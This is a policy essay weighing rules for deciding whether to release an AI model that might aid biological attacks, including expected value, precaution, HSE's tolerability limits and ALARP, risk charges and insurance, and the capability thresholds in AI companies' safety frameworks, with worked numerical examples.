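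In the AI example, maximin seems to favour withholding, since either kind of release could contribute to 2.5 million deaths. It would favour withholding even if the added chance were one in a trillion and $B$ were ten million. Resnik thinks the rule would probably forbid every gain-of-function experiment.

The argument for withholding also depends on ignoring the baseline risk. Attacks are possible without the model, so the worst outcome of withholding is also an attack that kills 2.5 million people, but with no new medicines. If the benefits of release are certain, the worst outcome of unrestricted release is the same attack with $B$ lives saved, so maximin, strictly applied, favours unrestricted release. It favours withholding only if we count only the harm the model causes and ignore the patients whom withholding harms.

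Most defenders of precaution want a milder rule. Resnik proposes responding to plausible and serious risks with reasonable measures, meaning measures that are effective and proportionate to the risk and that balance the values at stake. One possible compromise for the bird flu papers was to publish them without the sensitive details. Someone would have had to set up a system for giving those details to legitimate scientists, and freedom of information requests might have released them anyway.

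This version of precaution would probably lead to safeguarded release in the AI example. However, it doesn't show how large $B$ must be to justify removing the safeguards, and two officials who balance the values differently can both claim to be following it. Resnik accepts that the approach is qualitative. Critics are still right that precaution is vague, but this version doesn't ban everything risky.

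*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more definite version, in answer to critics such as McGinnis, who argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about whether it poses existential risks. The paper replies that precaution in international law goes with cost-effectiveness rather than cost-benefit analysis. A government first chooses how much protection it wants, then looks for the way to get it that gives up the least benefit. Suppose it decides that the model may add no more than 5,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguarded release and withholding both meet that goal, and safeguarded release gives up only 5% of the benefit, so the government can choose it without estimating $B$. The hard part is then choosing the goal. If the limit were 2,000, the government would have to withhold the model, even if $B$ were a million.

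Precaution is also a view about who bears the burden of proof. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* observes that people in the life sciences typically assume research is beneficial, while anyone who alleges a dual-use risk has to prove it. After the attacks of September 2001, by contrast, governments justified sweeping measures by fear of unlikely but very damaging attacks. When the evidence is as thin as it is for AI and biology, the burden of proof can settle the decision before anyone has estimated anything, and McGinnis's argument relies on that burden. The benefits of a particular model are also far from certain.

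### A fixed limit

HSE describes a family of rules based on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Under these rules, a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit. The risk manager therefore doesn't need $B$, and a developer can't use an optimistic forecast of cures to justify exceeding the limit. This is an advantage when the developer is also the main source of forecasts.

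Suppose the limit is an added chance of 0.1% a year of an attack that kills a million people or more. Unrestricted release, at 0.9%, would exceed the limit, while safeguarded release, at 0.09%, would meet it. But if the safeguards removed 88% of the risk instead of 90%, the figure would be 0.108% and the developer would have to withhold the model, even if that led to 400,000 more deaths a year. Nobody can measure a safeguard's performance to within two percentage points, so measurement error could decide whether the model is released. HSE also warns that limits of this kind often lead assessors to use worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality.

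Selgelid prefers to avoid bright lines. His framework has eight considerations, including how manageable the risks are and how important the research question is, and a project can do better or worse on each without passing or failing. This graded approach fits the ethics better, since 0.108% is hardly worse than 0.09%. But it is much harder to enforce, and a company under commercial pressure could describe almost any release as towards the acceptable end of the scale.

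A limit on each model also doesn't cap the total risk. Ten models that each add 0.09% would together add about 0.9%, even though each one passes. The problem gets worse if the limit applies to marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk but use it inconsistently, and compares it to a European transport rule that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, an unrestricted release may add almost no risk and therefore pass. The rival could have justified its own release in the same way, in which case nobody would have decided whether the total risk was acceptable.

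### Three bands and ALARP

HSE's scheme combines a fixed limit with a trade-off below it. Risks in the top band are unacceptable except in special circumstances. Those in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable" and usually need no further action. In between, people may tolerate a risk to gain a benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

| Boundary | HSE's guideline |
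|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year |
| Unacceptable for the public | Above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in a million a year |
| Intolerable accident at a major industrial site | 50 or more deaths, more often than once in 5,000 years |

The ALARP test comes from a court case about whether a coal company should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it. The test deliberately favours safety, so a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces this to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?"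 and "Why have I not done it?"

Applying HSE's numbers to the AI example leads to contradictory conclusions. The 22,500 expected deaths from unrestricted release, spread over a little more than eight billion people, come to a risk of about 2.7 in a million per person, which is near the bottom of the tolerable band. Safeguarded release, at 0.27 in a million, is broadly acceptable. A model would have to add more than 800,000 expected deaths a year to reach HSE's limit for the public.

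Both releases are intolerable under the rule for accidents with many deaths, which sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for events that kill more than 50 people. The added chance of an attack that kills 2.5 million people is about 1 in 110 a year without safeguards and 1 in 1,100 with them, so both releases exceed the limit.

HSE developed that rule with FN-curves, which plot the frequency of events that kill $N$ or more people against $N$. The guidance for chemical sites draws a line through the 50-death point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Extending the line to 2.5 million deaths gives a limit of once in 250 million years. The risk under unrestricted release would be more than two million times that limit. But Righetti's baseline risk, without any new model, is already 375,000 times the limit, so the line can't help anyone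 choose between the three options.

The criterion's 50-death point comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums, so it probably suits epidemics even less. HSE also treats its figures as guidelines that public concern can override. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that offer such activities, even though deaths had been rare.

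Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to FN-lines even for industrial sites, because the lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. In a made-up comparison, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,900 years fails the criterion, with about 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another plant could have accidents of every size up to a million deaths, but it passes because each is just rare enough to stay under the line, even though its expected deaths are about 0.14 a year, 14 times as many. Evans and Verlander would minimise average harm instead, which leads back to expected value.

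The ALARP part of the scheme applies to AI better than the limits do. HSE's guidance for chemical sites mentions a suggested upper value of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit at which a precaution is no longer required, with lower values for smaller risks. With a factor of 10, a developer could drop the safeguards only if the lives lost because of them, $0.05B$, exceeded ten times the 20,250 deaths they prevent, which means $B$ would have to be above 4.05 million. With the same factor, withholding would be required unless $B$ were above about 23,700.

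Giving safety more weight than cost makes sense when a company pays for the precaution and the public gets the safety. Here much of the loss falls on patients, and a factor of 10 would count one death from an attack as equal to ten deaths from disease, which is hard to justify. A regulator could instead apply the factor only to the developer's money and count lives equally. At the £1.65 million per death that the guidance uses, a developer might then have to spend up to £334 billion a year before the cost of these safeguards became grossly disproportionate. In practice, developers could not object that the safeguards were too expensive, but they could still argue that patients were losing too much.

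### Making the developer pay

All the rules so far need someone to weigh the benefit or decide that it doesn't count. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose a way to avoid this for risky biology. Risk experts would estimate only the expected harm and turn it into a price, which would be added to the cost of the research. Funders would then decide as usual whether the science was worth the cost.

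The proposal responds to the problem that a laboratory has less reason to prevent accidents if it doesn't pay for them. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007 because of badly maintained drains, nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent, and the government, farmers and shoppers bore the costs.

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. Governments could make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to estimate the risk well. Or a public body could estimate the risk and charge laboratories for it directly. Charging directly works better for misuse, because nobody has to prove afterwards that an attacker relied on a particular paper.

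At $8.75 million per death, the charge in the AI example would be about $197 billion a year for unrestricted release and $20 billion for safeguarded release. A developer would drop the safeguards only if it expected at least $177 billion a year in extra revenue, so it has a strong incentive to keep them.

The charge can leave a company with too little incentive to release a model at all. A science funder is supposed to care about the public benefit and can weigh it against the charge. A company compares the charge with its revenue, and most patients saved by a new drug don't pay the company whose model helped design it. If releasing a model with safeguards saved 100,000 lives a year but earned $15 billion, less than the charge, the company would withhold it. A government could correct this by paying part of the charge for uses with large public benefits, but it would then have to estimate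 those benefits, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

The charge would also be only as reliable as the risk estimate. In dollar terms, Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI help runs from $10.5 billion to $2.7 trillion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that interested parties would pressure a public assessor, and that no profit motive would counter that pressure.

A more basic problem with insurance is that the cover doesn't exist. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers policies for AI errors with limits of up to $50 million. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports Anthropic's own warning that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The attack in the example would do about $22 trillion of harm in deaths alone. Farquhar and colleagues foresaw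 this problem and suggested capping liability, as the United States has done for nuclear power since 1957, and using other regulation for the most extreme risks.

However, capping the insurance cover largely defeats the purpose of putting a price on the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, including biological ones. A sensible premium for a $2 billion policy would be at most $2 billion a year, a tenth of the expected harm from even the safeguarded release.

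Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, relies mainly on insurers' scrutiny of developers rather than on the price of cover. The nuclear industry's specialist insurer in the United States employs engineers, inspects plants regularly, and bases premiums partly on what they find. Insurers of AI developers could similarly refuse cover to any company that lacked certain safeguards. Trout also expects that, above a high enough limit, more cover would do little to increase a company's safety efforts. This is a reasonable case for insurance as a form of inspection. But Trout thinks ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million, so developers would have to form a jointly owned insurer or the government would have to compel the industry to provide one.

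Whether developers will be liable is also unsettled. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the US administration's support for legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But in April, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the bill would protect companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If its model helped an attacker, a company that met these conditions would pay no damages, so its insurer would have no liability to price.

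### Ten times the harm

In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps people find new viruses that could cause a pandemic. Multiplying its central values gives about 126,000 added deaths a year, more than five times the figure in the example. That is a good reason to also test the example with an attack that would kill 25 million people instead of 2.5 million, with the same probability.

| Rule | 22,500 added deaths | 225,000 added deaths |
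|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Safeguarded if $B$ is 2,370 to 405,000 | Safeguarded if $B$ is 23,700 to 4.05 million |
| Maximin, counting only added harm | Withhold | Withhold |
| Cheapest way to stay under 5,000 added deaths | Safeguarded | Withhold |
| Limit of 0.1% on the added chance | Safeguarded allowed | Safeguarded allowed |
| HSE's limits for individuals | Safeguarded broadly acceptable, unrestricted tolerable if ALARP | Both tolerable if ALARP |
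| HSE's 50-death limit | Both releases fail | Both releases fail |
| ALARP with a factor of 10, counting lives | Safeguarded if $B$ is 23,700 to 4.05 million | Safeguarded if $B$ is 237,000 to 40.5 million |
| Charge at $8.75 million per death | $197 billion, or $20 billion with safeguards | $2 trillion, or $197 billion with safeguards |

Under the expected-value rule, the larger harm makes the decision more cautious when $B$ is low or high. If $B$ is 20,000, the developer should now withhold the model instead of releasing it with safeguards. If $B$ is a million, it should now keep the safeguards instead of dropping them. For any $B$ between 23,700 and 405,000, it should still release the model with safeguards.

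Three of the rules give the same result when the death toll rises from 2.5 million to 25 million. Maximin already favoured withholding, and the 0.1% limit and the 50-death limit depend on how likely an attack is, not on how far the deaths exceed the threshold. All three therefore leave out a difference that matters.

### Heavy tails and infinite harms

Expected value is also hard to use when very large events are possible, because the result depends on the largest epidemic the analyst counts. Suppose the chance that an epidemic kills more than $x$ people is proportional to $1/x$. Each tenfold range then contributes equally to expected deaths, so epidemics that kill between one and ten million people add as much as those that kill between ten and 100 million. An analyst who counts epidemics from 100,000 deaths up to ten million will get half the expected deaths of one who counts up to a billion.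 If the largest epidemics are a little more common than this, they account for most of the total, as they do in the historical averages that Righetti compared.

This is less damaging than it sounds when the break-even points are far apart, because doubling the harm only doubles each of them. It becomes a serious problem if the harm has no upper limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe can make the severity appear infinite in a safety assessment, and suggests that ALARP eases the difficulty. ALARP helps only partly, because if the harm counts as infinite, no precaution is grossly disproportionate to it, and ALARP leads to withholding as surely as maximin does. The risk manager therefore needs a test of which scenarios are credible enough to count, since otherwise an invented catastrophe could be used to block any technology.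 Resnik requires some evidence that the harm could occur, and HSE builds what it calls credible scenarios, which range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. Both approaches leave room for judgement.

HSE also requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. But every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient who was waiting for a drug, so irreversibility applies to lost benefits as well as to misuse. An event that ended civilisation would be different in kind, since nobody would be left to recover from it. For an attack that kills 2.5 million people, it is more useful to ask whether the decision, rather than the harm, can be reversed.

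### What waiting is worth

Suppose $B$ is 500,000, a little above the upper break-even point. Unrestricted release, which means publishing the weights, then has a slightly higher expected value than safeguarded release, with a net 477,500 lives saved a year against 472,750. Now suppose the 22,500 added deaths a year are only an average. There is a 90% chance that the true figure is 2,500 and a 10% chance that it is 202,500, and researchers will know which after one year. The table gives the expected result over ten years.

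| Plan | Net lives saved |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 4,775,000 |
| Safeguarded release for a year, then choose | 4,912,000 |
| Withhold for a year, then choose | 4,439,000 |

Starting with safeguards leads to 4,750 more deaths in the first year but about 141,500 fewer over the next nine, because the developer can keep the safeguards if the news is bad. This gain exists only because publishing the weights is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw them when necessary, publishing at once would be slightly better.

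The plan is worthwhile even if the research has only about a one in 30 chance of revealing the true figure within the year. If nobody is running the studies, there is no such chance, and waiting brings no benefit to set against the 4,750 deaths. A larger laboratory trial might produce results within a year, but the case for waiting is weaker if most of the uncertainty is about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

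The last row of the table is the strongest form of the objection that precaution also causes deaths. Withholding the model for a year also lets the developer learn the true figure, but it gives up 477,500 lives in the meantime, far more than the information is worth. The result reverses when $B$ is small. If $B$ were 2,000, withholding for a year would lose no lives in expectation, because even safeguarded release would do slightly more harm than good. An argument for either delay or release therefore has to count both the deaths caused by delay and the expected deaths from an attack.

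Delay also tends to last longer than planned. HSE warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision. A developer or regulator that chooses to wait can guard against this by stating at the start which studies would change the decision, who will pay for them, and on what date the restrictions will end or tighten if the results are still unclear.

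## What limits have laws and companies set, and do benefits count in them?

Most of the rules above need an estimate of expected deaths, but the limits AI companies have set for themselves mostly don't. A company names an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it. This kind of limit is called a capability threshold. A risk threshold, such as the invented 0.1% limit, instead states how much harm, or how high a chance of harm, is too much.

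Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, set the pattern for other companies. Anthropic describes its commitments as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. A later METR survey, which Anterola and colleagues cite, found that nine of 12 company policies included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development.

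### What triggers the limits, and what follows

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and still appears to be current. Each sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons.

| Level | What triggers it | Compared with | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
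| Anthropic, known weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not stated | Keeps its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and security for the weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Extends those protections to more uses and advises governments on detection and response |
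| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Adds safeguards before outside release and tightens security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | Not stated | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

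At three of these four levels, the company adds or keeps safeguards and goes ahead with the release. Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, which lasts until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closer to setting a risk threshold. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it gives help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The biological threshold uses the same phrase, for help to people with low or moderate resources. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company reviews a written case that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Anterola and colleagues, who compared this version with rival companies' frameworks in July 2026, point out that in cybersecurity a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching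 Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do and Google DeepMind looks at the harm that would follow.

The wording is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's model, that could mean 2,000 people or 20 million. Righetti thinks about 200,000 of them could already do the laboratory work, so adding 2,000 would hardly change the risk, while enabling all 20 million would multiply the capable group by 100.

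### Whether benefits can offset the risk

OpenAI mentions cures and discoveries in the introduction to its framework but gives them no formal part in the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If they don't, potential benefits such as a cancer drug can't make up for it. On paper this is a fixed limit, like the top band of HSE's scheme. But OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently", so the benefits could still affect how strict the group is, and nobody outside the company would know. The group also tries to recommend measures that are as "non-disruptive as possible", so the disruption safeguards cause already has some influence. Google DeepMind's use of "manageable" also leaves room for benefits to affect the judgment.

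Anthropic explicitly considers benefits. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. In the first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated its risks as low and concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

Anthropic gives little evidence for the benefits. It lists discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits, scientific tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other developers can copy, and advice to governments, but it doesn't estimate how many lives any of this saves. Most of the list also describes the advantages of Anthropic remaining a leading AI company, rather than the benefit of releasing a particular model with particular safeguards. Nothing in it would help a risk manager choose between a strict biology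 filter and a looser one. Anthropic says the benefits section may have to carry more weight if the risks rise.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company had found a long-standing gap in its biological safeguards and raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report again concludes that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test, and remarks that Anthropic cannot be objective about this. Neither the benefits nor the overall risk has a number, so even a neutral author could not say how much worse the risk would have to get before the verdict changed.

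The August report gives some numbers for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates range from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten such groups. For an event that kills 70 million people, ten times the confirmed toll of COVID-19, that means between 350 and 140,000 expected deaths a year. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low, and objects that the chance of success ought to depend on how much AI helps. Anthropic summarises the biological risk as low but not negligible, and has no risk threshold to compare its estimate with.

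### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a way to connect limits on risk with limits on a model's abilities. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then use risk models to find the level of ability at which a model would reach that point, and base its decisions mostly on that level. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but much harder to check. An evaluator can test whether a model answers virology questions, but not whether it has raised the chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points.

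Righetti's model shows how a capability threshold could be derived from a risk limit. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic from an attack. In the model, one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the limit allows five more attacks per 1,000 years. Counting only STEM graduates, each percentage-point increase in the share who can do the laboratory work adds about 1.6 attacks per 1,000 years. An AI model would therefore reach the limit if it raised that share from 1% to the capability threshold of a little over 4%.

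If easier attacks also double the number of people willing to try, as Righetti assumes, the threshold drops to about 2%. Someone still has to guess about motivation, but now when setting the threshold instead of when deciding on release.

Small rises are also hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 4%, and about 2,000 in each group for a rise from 1% to 2%. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total. A company could use cheaper written tests instead, but would then have to guess how scores translate into success in the lab.

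The derivation is still worth doing, because it requires a company to state its assumptions. A threshold such as "meaningful help" also implies some level of acceptable risk, which the company may not know. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

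### What governments have asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, whereas HSE set the figures for its similar-sounding top band. A company may define its thresholds by the model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or some mixture. Raman and colleagues add that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the summit that they would also define thresholds before the next summit, in France. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found that companies were still setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

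The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows the same pattern. Its second draft, from December 2024, called on companies to describe when they would stop because they could not keep a risk "below an unacceptable level". Under the final version, from July 2025, companies that sign the code must write their own criteria for accepting systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, and may go ahead only if they judge that a model meets them.

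Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. Anterola and colleagues summarise the definition as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's rule for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, once in 5,000 years. The state laws give no frequency, so a company can't use their definition to tell whether an added chance of one in a million, or one in a hundred, is acceptable.

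California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds they set themselves. The law defines catastrophic risk without reference to benefits, but a company may consider them in its framework, as Anthropic does. The law also covers smaller events than some companies do. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall below OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", which starts at thousands of people.

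### Two attempts at a common limit

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise companies and regulators setting such limits to choose a base case and decide in advance which increases over it are minimal and which are substantial. They recommend setting the threshold some way below the point of real danger, since both the risk and the safeguards are uncertain, and involving people from outside the industry. They would accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and prefer to err on the side of safety.

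The safety margin is the most useful part of Raman and colleagues' approach for biology. In the worked example, a company could act when the success rate reached 2% instead of 4%, which would also cover a doubling in willingness to attack. But the safeguards can hold back useful research, and the approach has no step for deciding how much of that loss to accept. Raman and colleagues also apply "intolerable" to a much wider set of harms, including discrimination and misinformation. A regulator could count these harms because they already happen, and one procedure probably doesn't suit both them and an attack that has never occurred.

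Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that every company would share, along with one way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare companies. Companies could still be stricter. Their method makes explicit something that a capability threshold leaves out, namely who can get the model:

$$\text{harm under a given form of release} = s \times \text{harm under public access}$$

The value of $s$ is 1 for access through a company's ordinary public service, lower for vetted users, and can be higher than 1 for open weights. As a made-up example, a model that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year under public access might add 100 if only vetted laboratories could use it ($s = 0.1$) and 3,000 if anyone could download it ($s = 3$). The model has the same ability in all three cases, so each release would cross the same capability threshold.

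Anterola and colleagues fill in the method only for cybercrime, with assumptions that they label as illustrations, so biology still has no common minimum.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Companies have had to apply these thresholds without knowing whether a model had crossed them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could release a model with its lighter protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It applied the stricter protections because it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. This was partly due to results like those of its planning trial.

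In August 2025, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution. The test for that level is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could.

In both cases, the burden of proof lay with those who thought the model was safe. That was sensible, and it caused fairly little disruption because the companies added safeguards and still sold their products. A company has much more reason to demand proof of danger when a threshold would halt its work.

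Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in its next decision of this kind. It treated Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as over the threshold for known weapons but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The company had also rewritten the threshold that year, in a revision dated 26 May. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) says the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. This is plausible, because AI speeds up nearly all research, so "significantly help" might soon apply to any good model, and the shortage of top specialists may be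 what prevents new weapons. But on Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 seems to meet the old wording. Anthropic changed the limit at about the time its models reached it, so it should expect people to doubt its reason, even if the new wording is good.

Crossing the threshold might have changed little in practice. It would mainly have led Anthropic to extend its protections to more biological uses. Mowshowitz describes the filters the company put on biology anyway as "draconian", so it seems to have taken much of the precaution while saying that the threshold did not require it.

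OpenAI's Critical level was first tested in cybersecurity, where the same rule about halting development applies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the rest. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, less than four weeks later, as the company's first at the Critical level. If biology follows this precedent, "halt further development" will mean a partial pause while engineers strengthen the safeguards.

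Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had built a stronger system, called Model 2, and had no plans to release it. This is weak evidence that risk outweighed benefit, because The Next Web describes Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models. Capability thresholds appeal to companies because abilities are easier to measure than risks, but that advantage shrinks when the tests stop registering improvements.

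### If others would create the risk anyway

All three companies make their precautions depend to some extent on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind says its framework will reduce risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

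Anthropic has changed its commitments the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy required it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. If one developer paused and the others went on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

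The argument has merit. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival company's model, a refusal does not stop the attacker and may delay a vaccine researcher by a week.

However, a company that reasons this way has to measure benefits against the same baseline. If a rival's very similar model already saves 100,000 lives a year and adds 20,000 deaths, the company may fairly count only the 200 deaths its own model would add, but then it must also count only the 1,000 extra lives that model would save.

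The argument also assumes that the rival's model will stay as it is. That is reasonable for open weights, which nobody can recall. But a rival that runs its model on its own servers could add safeguards later, and would be more likely to if its competitors kept theirs.

The more serious difficulty is that the baseline creeps upwards. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 5% to the risk at the time. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but the total rises by

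$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

If the yearly chance of an epidemic starts at Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and each epidemic kills 2.5 million people, expected deaths rise from 3,750 a year to about 6,100. No single release adds more than about 290 deaths a year. If a regulator had instead capped the total increase at 20% over the original baseline, the fourth release would have exceeded the cap.

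OpenAI's conditions address part of this. Before relaxing its safeguards, it has to confirm rigorously that a rival has already released such a system, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company. But if every company adopted the same clause, all of them could drop to just above the weakest, and an attacker would then have many poorly guarded models to choose from. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "meaningfully" applies to each change or to all of them together. If it applies to each change, ten successive 5% increases in risk might all be allowed.

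Anthropic's conditions mostly concern disclosure and approval. If the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. It has promised to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and cannot show that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger it.

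A fixed baseline keeps a risk threshold from becoming harder to reach as rivals' models improve. OpenAI compares its High level with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares its novel-weapons level with the AI models of 2023. California's definition of catastrophic risk also keeps rivals' models out of the comparison. It excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a large AI model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous output by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too.

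The drawback of a 2021 baseline is that every leading model may now exceed it, and then it can't help anyone choose between two of them. Marginal risk is the better measure for that choice, and for deciding whether one company's extra filter would prevent any harm. Anthropic's February report shows that a company can use both. For each threat, Anthropic considers how much its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. With ten similar companies, the added risk could stay at 5% while the overall risk reached 63%.

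## Can safeguards remove the risk and keep the benefit?

The safeguards in the hypothetical release example removed 90% of the added harm and only 5% of the benefit, which made safeguarded release the best option across a wide range of estimates. Real safeguards could approach those figures if the most dangerous requests make up a small part of useful biology work. For example, a chemist designing a cancer drug loses nothing when a model declines to help make a virus more contagious.

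The share of the benefit that a safeguard removes, $c$, depends on three other shares:

$$c = s \times b + (1 - s) \times f$$

Here $s$ is the share of the benefit that comes from sensitive work, meaning work close to the danger. The safeguard blocks a fraction $b$ of that work and, by mistake, a fraction $f$ of everything else. Suppose a filter blocks all the sensitive work and 1% of the rest. If sensitive work provides 2% of the benefit, the filter removes about 3% of the total benefit. If it provides 20%, the filter removes about 21%. With this filter, the 5% in the example is right only if $s$ is about 4%.

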